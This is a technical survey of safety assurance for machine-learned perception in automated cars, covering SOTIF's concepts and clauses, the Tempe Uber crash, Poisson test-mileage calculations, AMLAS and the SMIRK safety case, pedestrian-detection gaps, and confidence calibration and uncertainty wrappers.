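| It delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Insufficiency of specification |
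| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency brake without fully replacing it | Insufficiency of specification |
| The operator watched a television show | Supervision |
| Uber removed the second operator and rarely checked the videos | Supervision |

The first row is debatable. The NTSB attributes the misclassification in one passage to a design that did not account for jaywalkers, and in another to the general difficulty of recognising objects. These causes are hard to separate in a trained component, because it often fails to learn what its developers failed to specify. The pedestrians missed by SMIRK, the experimental emergency brake described earlier, are a clearer case of a performance insufficiency, because the specification required braking but the network failed to detect them.

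ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, the built-in mistakes that ISO 26262 already covers. It treats them separately because the remedies differ. A programmer can fix a bug by comparing the code with the specification, but that doesn't help when the specification itself needs correcting.

Putze and colleagues traced the standard's definitions term by term and showed that they are circular. The standard explains both functional insufficiency and triggering condition by reference to "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines. Its diagrams present hazardous behaviour as whatever an insufficiency causes when a triggering condition activates it. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, then deriving the other terms from these. The circularity probably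 does little damage in everyday engineering, but it is a problem for anyone calculating a risk, who has to decide which events to count.

### Four kinds of scenario

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3. They shrink Area 2 by changing the system until it handles a known scenario safely, which moves that scenario to Area 1. They shrink Area 3 by discovering hazardous scenarios they had not thought of. These move to Area 2 and stay there until someone fixes the system or restricts its use.

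The Tempe crash fits Area 2 better than the unforeseen hazards it is often cited to illustrate. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for such encounters on a closed course. The company therefore knew about the scenario but had not made handling it a software requirement. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, allow for jaywalking and brake without delay in an emergency. In a simulation of the same crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

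Putze and colleagues describe a scenario that a developer could more easily overlook, in which plates of ice slide off the roof of a truck ahead. A car that cannot see the ice will not leave extra distance, and one that notices it falling may swerve into the next lane. These reactions involve different insufficiencies and need different remedies, and developers can work on them only after someone has thought of the scenario.

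### From specification to field monitoring

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's activities clause by clause. Developers begin by specifying the function and its design (Clause 5). They then look for hazards that could arise even if the system works as specified (Clause 6). For an automatic emergency brake, one such hazard is ghost braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. Developers must also look for hazards outside the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the function is designed for.

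The hazard evaluation is simpler than in ISO 26262 and produces no ASIL. Analysts ask only whether people can generally control the hazard and whether it is harmless. If it is neither generally controllable nor harmless, as with ghost braking, the developers must set an acceptance criterion, a level of remaining risk that they must show the system does not exceed. Putze and colleagues regard this evaluation as a step backwards because it reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions, drops exposure and gives no general reason for doing so. An advantage of dropping exposure is that analysts cannot exclude a hazard from further analysis merely because it is rare.

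Developers can justify an acceptance criterion in several ways. They can require a new system to be at least as good as a comparable established one, or to prevent more harm than it causes. They can also reduce the risk until reducing it further would be unreasonably difficult, or compare the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

Next, developers search systematically for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them (Clause 7). Before moving on, they must show that the remaining risk is likely to meet the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Without the second requirement, an emergency brake that never recognised wheelchair users could pass because its average risk was low. If they cannot show both, they modify the system (Clause 8), for instance by using a better sensor or switching the function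 off in heavy rain, and repeat the analysis.

Once the design looks adequate, they plan how to test it (Clause 9). They test the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle in known scenarios (Clause 10) and look for unknown ones, for instance through long-term fleet tests (Clause 11). They then assemble the results into an argument that supports a recommendation to release the system (Clause 12). After release, they monitor the cars in the field and check whether they estimated the remaining risk correctly (Clause 13).

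The sequence is thorough but contains few binding requirements. Putze and colleagues found "shall" statements only in the objectives of each clause, in fairly abstract wording, and none of the central clauses requires a developer to quantify risk. Civil aviation, by contrast, sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. SOTIF's flexibility makes it usable for technology that nobody can yet measure well, but it also lets two companies follow the standard with very different amounts of evidence.

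### The 2019 and 2022 editions

The two editions differ mainly in how much automation they cover. Engineers grade automation on SAE International's scale. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At level 4 the car needs no such person within the conditions it was designed for, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere.

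| | 2019 specification | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Levels 1 and 2, and emergency systems | Levels 1 to 5, and emergency systems |
| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |
| Term for what sets off the hazard | Triggering event | Triggering condition |
| After the sale | No separate clause | Clause 13 on the operation phase |
| Machine learning | Annex G on off-line training | Annex D.2 |

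ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) allowed developers to consider it for higher levels of automation but warned that they might need additional measures. Uber intended its software for level 4, so the document would not have fully covered the Tempe car even if it had existed at the time. The 2022 standard would not have fully applied either, because ISO limits its scope to series-production vehicles.

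Both editions mention machine learning in their introductions as a source of the problems the standard addresses. The 2022 edition's overview of hazards also has a separate row for insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, which it assigns to SOTIF. This made clear that SOTIF covers a neural network that misses pedestrians while its hardware and code work properly. Both editions discuss how to build or check such a network in informative annexes, which offer guidance but contain no requirements. The 2019 annex has no more than two pages on off-line training, in which a model learns from stored data before it goes into a car. In the 2022 edition, machine learning shares an annex of about 20 pages with other special topics, such as communication between vehicles and infrastructure.

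The addition of Clause 13 probably matters more for learned components. It extends the workflow past the decision to release the system, where it ended before 2022. Traffic changes after the sale, and a car whose network was trained before electric scooters became common may encounter many of them. ISO lists the 2022 standard as "to be revised", and a second edition is in preparation.

### What SOTIF leaves out

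Besides faults, SOTIF excludes cybersecurity, which has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes harm caused directly by the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor, and hazards like fire and electric shock unless the intended function causes them. It does not cover established systems with trusted test methods either, and ISO gives stability control and airbags as examples. Spanfelner and colleagues had used an airbag that fired in a pothole to argue for covering functional insufficiencies, but SOTIF mostly excludes that type of system.

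The most important exclusion from SOTIF is "feature abuse", which ISO describes as deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The 2019 edition used the term more narrowly, for intentional alterations to the system's operation. SOTIF does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and ISO gives the example of a driver who stops paying attention while using a level 2 system. Another example is a driver who thinks the automation is on when it is off. Developers must design for such behaviour.

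The Tempe operator's case shows how blurred the boundary between abuse and foreseeable misuse is. She knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, and NTSB called her long glances at her phone "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", which could count as abuse under the 2022 wording. But NTSB also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. That would make it foreseeable misuse, which the developer should have guarded against. The second reading is more useful for safety because inattention is common and a developer can address it, for example with the attention-monitoring camera that Uber installed after the crash.

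The exclusion is defensible for cars, since few drivers try to crash their own car. It fits chatbots much less well, because some users look for ways to make them cause harm.

### How far a car must drive to prove it is safe

An acceptance criterion is only useful if developers can show that they have met it. The 2022 standard explains one way in Annex C, which Betschinske and colleagues set out in detail. Suppose that dangerous events occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile. Over T miles a car will have rT events on average, and under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for such events, the probability of having none at all is

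P(0 events) = e^(−rT)

If the true rate were r or higher, a clean run of T miles would have at most this probability. Developers pick a small value a for the risk of passing an unsafe car by luck, and choose T so that e^(−rT) = a. Taking logarithms gives

T = −ln(a) / r

If the car drives T = −ln(a)/r miles without an event, testers can state with confidence 1 − a that the event rate is below r per mile. For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is about 3, so the car must drive about three times the distance in which one event would be expected at rate r.

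Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to deaths. Both worked at RAND, a US research institute. Four days after the Tempe crash, Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted the central calculation to a mailing list for safety engineers. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, they would have to cover

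T = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. When the study came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, according to Paddock in a report by GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. That is less than half a percent of the distance.

The test is also hard for a safe car to pass. A car as safe as the average driver would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would complete them without a death only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. Developers could decide in advance to allow one death, but by the same Poisson calculation they would then need about 435 million miles. They cannot keep driving after a failed test until the average looks better, because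 this raises the chance of passing an unsafe car.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. This holds when nothing is known about a car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on the same mailing list, pointed out that developers have other evidence. On this view, test miles add to the confidence that careful design and earlier tests already justify. The contributor still found strong claims hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence, which also needs justification.

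### Breaking the target into smaller ones

Less serious events are more frequent and therefore easier to measure, and Annex C uses this to reduce the test mileage required. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one rear-end collision every 2 million km, and that an emergency brake must not cause them more often than that. If the developers treated every ghost braking as a collision, they would have to drive 6 million km without any ghost braking. But if another car is following closely in one out of five cases, and its driver fails to stop in one out of ten of those, only one ghost braking in 50 leads to a collision. The tolerable rate is then one ghost braking per 40,000 km, and the developers only have to drive 120,000 km without any.

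The saving depends entirely on the two fractions. Putze and colleagues object that the standard's example treats such numbers as known from field data, although they may depend on the car under test. A car that drives mostly on motorways will be followed at different distances from one that stays in town. The example also considers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can lead to the same injury, and developers would have to add up their contributions.

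In scenario-based testing, developers divide traffic further into classes of scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. They vary the speeds, distances and lighting within each class and run the variants in simulation, on a test track or on the road. *Driving to safety* had already named scenario tests and simulation among the possible supplements to test-driving. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers then turn the overall acceptance criterion into a validation target for each class, with a required coverage and statistical confidence.

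Annex C also gives a formula for the rate of a hazardous behaviour, which is the rate of its triggering condition multiplied by the probability that the system fails when the condition occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range once every 10,000 km, and the acceptance criterion allows one miss per million km. The system may then fail in at most 1% of these encounters. About 300 staged tests without a miss would show this with 95% confidence, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. On ordinary roads, the developers would have to drive 3 million km to meet 300 such pedestrians. With staged tests, they must still estimate how often people step out, and any doubt about that figure lowers confidence in the result. The test pedestrians must also resemble real ones in whatever respects matter to the network, which is difficult to check when nobody knows which features it has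 learned to use.

### Scenarios that nobody thought of

Scenario-based testing works well for Area 2 and would have suited the jaywalker in Tempe. Area 3 is a different matter, because a developer cannot write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. The formula that Putze and colleagues propose for adding up risks makes this limit explicit:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(harm | E, B, T)

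Here T is a triggering condition, B is the hazardous behaviour it causes, and E is the resulting hazardous event. The vertical bar means "given that", and the sum covers all the combinations the developers have identified. The sum is an upper limit on the risk only if harm can arise in no other way, because it leaves out any combination the developers missed, however dangerous.

Developers can find surprises by choosing difficult routes or by letting a simulator search for failures. But these methods search where someone expects trouble, so finding nothing new is little evidence about hazards elsewhere. Ordinary driving avoids this bias but finds hazards slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 different hazardous scenarios, and a car meets each one once in 100 million km. The car then meets one of them every 100,000 km on average, which is far too often. A test fleet that drives a million km will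 meet about ten. If the developers fix all ten, 990 remain and the rate has fallen by only 1%. If there were only ten hazardous scenarios, each a hundred times as common, the same million km would uncover about six of them, and fixing those six would cut the rate by about 60%. How much testing lowers the rate therefore depends on how many rare scenarios there are, which developers cannot know in advance.

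Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing the test mileage, including scenario-based testing, simulated fleets and arguments from redundant sensors. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their grades are subjective. Continental, a supplier to carmakers, funded the work, but it pays for such tests and so had good reason to hope for a different result. Some hazardous scenarios will therefore be discovered only when customers encounter them, even after a careful release.

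## Research that turned training data into safety evidence, 2017 to 2023

Developers who want to release a learned pedestrian detector have to justify its safety without a complete specification or hundreds of millions of test miles. From 2017, researchers tried to do this with an assurance argument, which links a safety claim to evidence in a structured way. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case. Much of the evidence concerned the training data, which largely determine what a trained component does.

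### An argument organised by causes of failure

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) presents a safety argument for a neural network that detects objects in a self-driving car's camera images. Its top claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. The argument excludes hardware faults and ordinary bugs, which ISO 26262 covers.

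The claim needs measurable requirements behind it. Burton and his co-authors give a template in which the network must locate persons from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a miss rate X3 and a false-alarm rate X4. They leave these values open because they depend on the rest of the car. A slow car can safely detect a pedestrian later, and a radar can make up for some of the camera's misses. The argument also rests on stated assumptions about which objects appear on the road and how often, the quality of the camera image, and whether this type of network can do the job.

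They then divide the top claim according to what could make a trained network inadequate.

| Claim that needs evidence | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The training data reflect the environment | Dangerous situations are so rare in the data that the network learns little about them |
| The network copes with a changing environment | Pedestrians' appearance changes over the years |
| It behaves uniformly across critical situations | A tiny change to an image produces a confident wrong answer |
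| It copes with differences between the training computer and the car | An image filter in the car alters the input |
| It copes with changes to the system around it | A new car model has a different lens or a higher camera |

The evidence could come from tests, the coverage of the training data, estimates of the network's uncertainty, checks while driving, and methods for explaining the network's output. One such method, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result, so it might reveal that a network recognised pedestrians by the stripes of the crosswalk.

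An assessor can check which cause of failure each piece of evidence addresses, which a single accuracy figure does not allow. But the argument is only as complete as its list of causes, which came from the research literature of the time. Burton and his co-authors offered the argument as an example, not a full safety case, and expected the evidence to require entirely new verification techniques. In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of such networks. Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) sorted the evidence into four categories according to what each contributes to the argument.

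### AMLAS, from safety requirement to deployed model

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) at the University of York wrote reusable templates for assurance arguments in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The templates grew into AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in full in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS is free guidance, not a standard, and mainly concerns models trained on labelled examples before deployment.

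It has six stages. In each one, developers produce certain artefacts (documents, data sets or the model itself) and use them to fill in a template argument. They draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to the reasoning and evidence behind them.

| Stage | Main artefacts | What the argument must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | The component meets them in its defined environment |
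| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, with results of their validation | They preserve the intent of the safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log, internal test results | The team chose and trained the model suitably |
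| 5. Verification | Results from tests or mathematical proofs, a verification log | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | A log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results | The whole system stays safe despite the model's expected errors |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the early stages with a pedestrian detector. Stage 1 might require the component to identify people on or near a crossing in their correct position from 50 metres away. The network outputs boxes in an image, so Stage 2 has to translate "correct position" into requirements for those boxes, for example that a box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. Experts can review the translation. Developers can also test the requirements before training a model, by simulating a system that meets them exactly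 and checking whether it is safe.

The verification data in Stage 5 stay hidden from the developers, because someone who knows which images a model fails on can train it on those images without fixing the wider weakness. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the people who collect these data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

In Stage 6, developers assume the model will make mistakes and design the surrounding system to tolerate them. In one example, a detector is right on 80% of single images, and the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If errors were independent, the majority of five images would be right 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because consecutive images look almost the same, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one image is likely to miss them in the next.

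AMLAS does not set an acceptable error rate. It takes the system's safety requirements, including the tolerable risk, from elsewhere and assumes they are right. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, adds that the evidence is costly to produce, most of the work is manual, and the method does not adequately address systems that keep learning after release. The York group has kept developing the approach, most recently in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025).

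### Four properties of a data set

In Stage 3 of AMLAS, developers replace part of the missing specification with a description of what the pedestrian images must contain. They set requirements for four properties of the data. Relevance is how well the data match the conditions in which the model will work. Completeness is whether they cover the ways those conditions vary. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind, and accuracy concerns whether labels and measurements are right.

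*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020) sets out requirements of this type, which the SMIRK team adapted for its simulated emergency brake. The following requirements are typical, each with a way to check it.

| Property | Requirement for the pedestrian detector | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows a road from the position of the car's own camera | Compare camera height, angle and image format with the car's |
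| Completeness | Images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and at all speeds up to 15 km/h | Divide the ranges into steps and look for empty ones |
| Balance | The data represent genders and age groups fairly | Compare their shares with a chosen reference population |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | Measure the boxes against the pedestrian's exact outline |

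Borg and colleagues removed the word "sufficient" from the completeness requirements they had inherited, to make them more specific. An assessor can check whether a data set contains pedestrians at 70 metres, but not whether it contains a sufficient range of distances.

The number of images needed for a complete dataset grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. One image of each would show only that the dataset includes every combination. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1% of images in each combination, developers would need about 300 images of each without a failure, or about five million in total. Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems cannot have complete data, and ask developers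 to find the gaps and explain why each is acceptable.

Balance requires a decision about what the data should resemble. The SMIRK team compared its data with Swedish statistics.

| Group | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Deadly accidents | SMIRK data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0 to 19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

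The team modelled its data on deadly accidents, then raised the share of women to avoid a gender bias. Starting from all accidents would have meant about twice as many children. Either choice is defensible, but a team that doesn't choose gets whatever mix its source supplies. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure whose reported accuracy was very good, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. They warn that results in use could fall far short for groups barely represented in the data.

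Labelling errors affect both training and testing. An unmarked pedestrian in a training image teaches the network to treat that person as background, and one in a test image makes a correct detection count as a false alarm. Radlak and colleagues suspect that missing labels in public data sets explain some weaknesses of published detectors. The labelling procedure also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists had settled each label together instead of by majority vote.

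### A safety case that anyone can read

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's complete safety case, with the code and data, and believe the safety case was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. They chose a very small operational design domain so that they could finish. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

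To generate the images, the team ran each of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue through 616 scenarios, which varied the person's speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. The developers trained the detector on three of the figures, used two for internal tests and left three for verification by engineers from another company. Keeping whole figures apart was sound, because in such a uniform world a detector could otherwise pass by recognising figures from its training data.

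On the verification data, which comprised 208,884 images, the testers measured the detector with and without the monitor that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
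| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the detector raised too many false alarms. Adding the monitor cut false alarms by a factor of 14 but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, for runs of five images, it met only the 3% limit they tested, not the 1% limit in the written requirement.

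The team also tested the whole system in simulated drives. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and no detector could have prevented the crash. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes.

Borg and colleagues claim a complete safety case for this component in this domain, and little more. They write that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how their argument would apply to one. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Because the industrial partners were worried about liability, the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The team admits that this weakens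 the safety case, and the partners' worry suggests that commercial developers will be slow to publish their own.

### Whom the detector missed

SMIRK's published tables also show how gaps in training data lead to unequal detection. The three figures in the development images were a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The only child in the catalogue was among the verification figures. The 12.5% share of children therefore applies to all the data combined, and the images used to train the detector contained no children.

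Within 80 metres this did little harm, and the complete component missed the child in only 0.6% of images. Beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer applied, it missed the child in 24% of images and the adults in about 0.03%. Borg and colleagues plausibly attribute the distant misses to the few pixels a child occupies, but the lack of children in the training images may also have contributed, and these results cannot separate the two causes.

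The results for another figure, a male road worker, are more troubling because they fall within the operating domain. The detector alone missed him in 54 images and missed a woman in business clothes, who appeared about equally often, in 74. With the monitor added, the misses rose to 2,600 for him and 87 for her. The monitor had apparently learned what ordinary clothes look like and rejected many images of the worker as unfamiliar. Subtracting figures in the published tables shows that nearly all his misses with the monitor occurred within 50 metres, where they make up 8% to 9% of his images. This exceeds the 7% limit, which the component met only on average.

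Borg and colleagues report these misses under "male pedestrians" because the road worker was the only man in the verification data. They checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but not for him. In the simulated drives, the car braked in all four scenarios in which he appeared, so the misses do not prove that it would have hit him. Still, a real emergency braking system that worked less well for people who work on the road would have a serious defect, and an average over all pedestrians would hide it.

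### Industry projects and general data standards

Larger organisations were working on the same problem. Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a German project in which 28 partners set out to make the safety of AI in cars verifiable. They worked on networks that draw boxes around objects, as SMIRK's detector does.

Standards bodies also addressed data quality with the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which supplies general terms and measures for analytics and machine learning in any industry. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), found that the automotive sector lagged behind general AI standardisation in recognising how much safety depends on data and on a system's whole life cycle. The survey also found that it was still unclear how biased data, poor data quality or a change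 in conditions affects safety. A team can therefore show that its data set has improved without being able to say how many missed pedestrians this prevents.

### Attributes that nobody chose

The SMIRK team specified balance by gender and age because the simulator's catalogue offered no other ethical dimensions. But the largest gap in the results within the operating domain was between one man in work clothes and everyone else. This is the main objection to safety cases built on data, because covering the chosen attributes provides no evidence about any others.

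Good overall results give little protection against failures on rare cases. Suppose 1% of pedestrians carry a large umbrella and a detector misses all of them. The overall miss rate rises by about one percentage point, which could easily stay within a 7% limit, and testers who have not labelled umbrellas have no reason to look for the cause. Simulated data make the problem worse, because SMIRK's simulator showed only what someone had scripted, whereas images from real roads contain umbrellas whether or not anyone thought of them.

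One answer is to choose more attributes. Radlak and colleagues want test data to cover the long catalogue of computer-vision hazards they cite. This makes it less likely that a hazard is overlooked, but the catalogue also contains only what its compilers thought of.

Hawkins and colleagues rely partly on independent testers, who may think of situations the developers did not. They suggest combinations such as high-beam headlights in fog on an icy road, with another car approaching on the wrong side. SMIRK offers some support for this approach, since its failures to detect the road worker appear in the results only because the team had kept him out of development. But someone also has to notice such a result, and the team's log of known errors discusses children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the road worker.

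In a 2018 blog post, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton conceded that a perfect assurance argument "will never be possible during design time" and wrote that developers must keep monitoring performance in the field. Monitoring could reveal weaknesses in the network and false assumptions about the environment. As the evidence improved, developers could give the network more responsibility for safety.

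This is the most convincing answer, since real traffic contains the attributes that nobody chose. But a car that misses a pedestrian does not record the miss, so detecting it requires another source of information, such as a radar echo where the camera found nothing, or a person who disappears between one image and the next. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann had already proposed both checks in 2017, but neither helps with a pedestrian whom all the sensors miss throughout.

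## Research on uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs, 2017 to 2026

Software cannot react to a pedestrian whom every sensor misses, but some errors come with warning signs, such as a dark image, a low confidence score or an object unlike anything in the training data. A car that detects these signs can slow down or ask the driver to take over before a wrong output does harm. Researchers have developed two main tools for this, one that estimates how likely an output is to be wrong and one that rejects unfamiliar inputs.

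### Three sources of uncertainty

In 2018 Kläs and Vollmer proposed sorting a model's uncertainty by its cause. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), an overview from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, explains the scheme and uses a network that reads traffic signs as an example.

| Source | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | The network confuses two similar signs in a clear image | More training data or a better type of model |
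| Data quality | Darkness, poor focus or low resolution obscures the sign | Measuring image quality and trusting poor images less |
| Scope compliance | A network tested on German signs meets American ones | Checking that the car is still where it should be |

Engineers also use an older division of uncertainty into two kinds, which Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, their account of how BMW assessed its first level 3 system. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot remove, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the lane. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce, such as a wheel's exact diameter just after the car starts. In Kläs and Vollmer's scheme, noise in the world mostly counts as poor data quality, and limited training as poor model fit. Their third source, use outside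 the intended scope, deserves its own category because test results from inside that scope give no statistical guarantee outside it.

A network can also end up operating outside its scope because its surroundings change, even if the car stays in the same town. Kläs gives the example of a scope covering all German traffic signs valid in 2016. The following year, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs.

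### When a confidence of 95% means 85%

A pedestrian detector is well calibrated if 90% of the boxes with a confidence score of 0.9 really contain a pedestrian. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) defines in this way:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Testers sort the N outputs into bins by confidence. Bin b contains n_b outputs with average confidence conf(b), and acc(b) is the share of them that are correct. For detectors, acc(b) is the precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. An invented example with 1,000 boxes shows the calculation.

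| Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The weighted gaps add up to an error of 0.09. A braking system that treats a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the box is correct would allow for one false box in 20, when three in 20 are false.

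The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling. The detector computes a raw score s for each box and converts it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Developers replace s with s/T and choose the temperature T on data they did not use for training. Here T = 1.7 reduces the calibration error from 0.09 to about 0.01. The correction needs no retraining, but it doesn't change how the boxes rank by confidence, so the detector gets no better at telling pedestrians from other objects.

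A detector can have a low calibration error and still have serious weaknesses. In the example, 72% of all the boxes are correct, so a detector that gave every box a score of 0.72 would have an error of zero, although its scores would be useless for telling good boxes from bad ones. Missed pedestrians do not affect the error, because they have no box. The average can also conceal differences within the image. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors are generally less well calibrated at the edges of the image, where people stepping off the pavement first appear, than in the middle.

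*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) recounts that Guo and others introduced the modern way of estimating calibration error in 2017 and concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident. Their work also popularised temperature scaling. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes modern detectors for driving as still poorly calibrated, especially when conditions differ from those in the training data. Standard corrections work well on familiar data but fail in such conditions because they apply the same adjustment to every input. For example, a temperature fitted in clear weather may be wrong in heavy snow.

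Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore vary the temperature from object to object. They first record the network's internal features for objects it detected correctly in the training data, and fit a statistical model of how common each combination of features is. In operation, the temperature for each object depends on how common its features are according to this model. On nuScenes, a public collection of real driving data, the method beat the standard corrections for both a camera-based detector and a laser-based one, in familiar and changed conditions. But it can correct the confidence for an unfamiliar object only if the statistical model rates that object's features as uncommon.

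### Wrapping a model in a bounded error estimate

A network's own confidence score can also miss information that would help predict its errors. Kläs points out that training tends to discard information such as an image's low resolution, because it does not help the network recognise the sign in the image. In 2019 Kläs and Sembach proposed estimating uncertainty outside the network, with an uncertainty wrapper that treats the network as a black box. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the approach.

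Developers first choose factors that affect input quality, such as rain and darkness. They run the finished network on labelled test images and use a decision tree to divide the images into groups, called leaves, with different error rates. For each leaf, they calculate an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. The following figures are invented, and the bounds are at 95% confidence.

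| Leaf | Test images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.85% |
| Daylight, rain | 500 | 10 | 2% | 3.4% |
| Darkness, rain | 200 | 6 | 3% | 5.8% |

The bound for rain in darkness is almost twice the observed rate because it is calculated from only 200 images. More images bring the bound closer to the observed rate, which gives developers a reason to test the difficult conditions.

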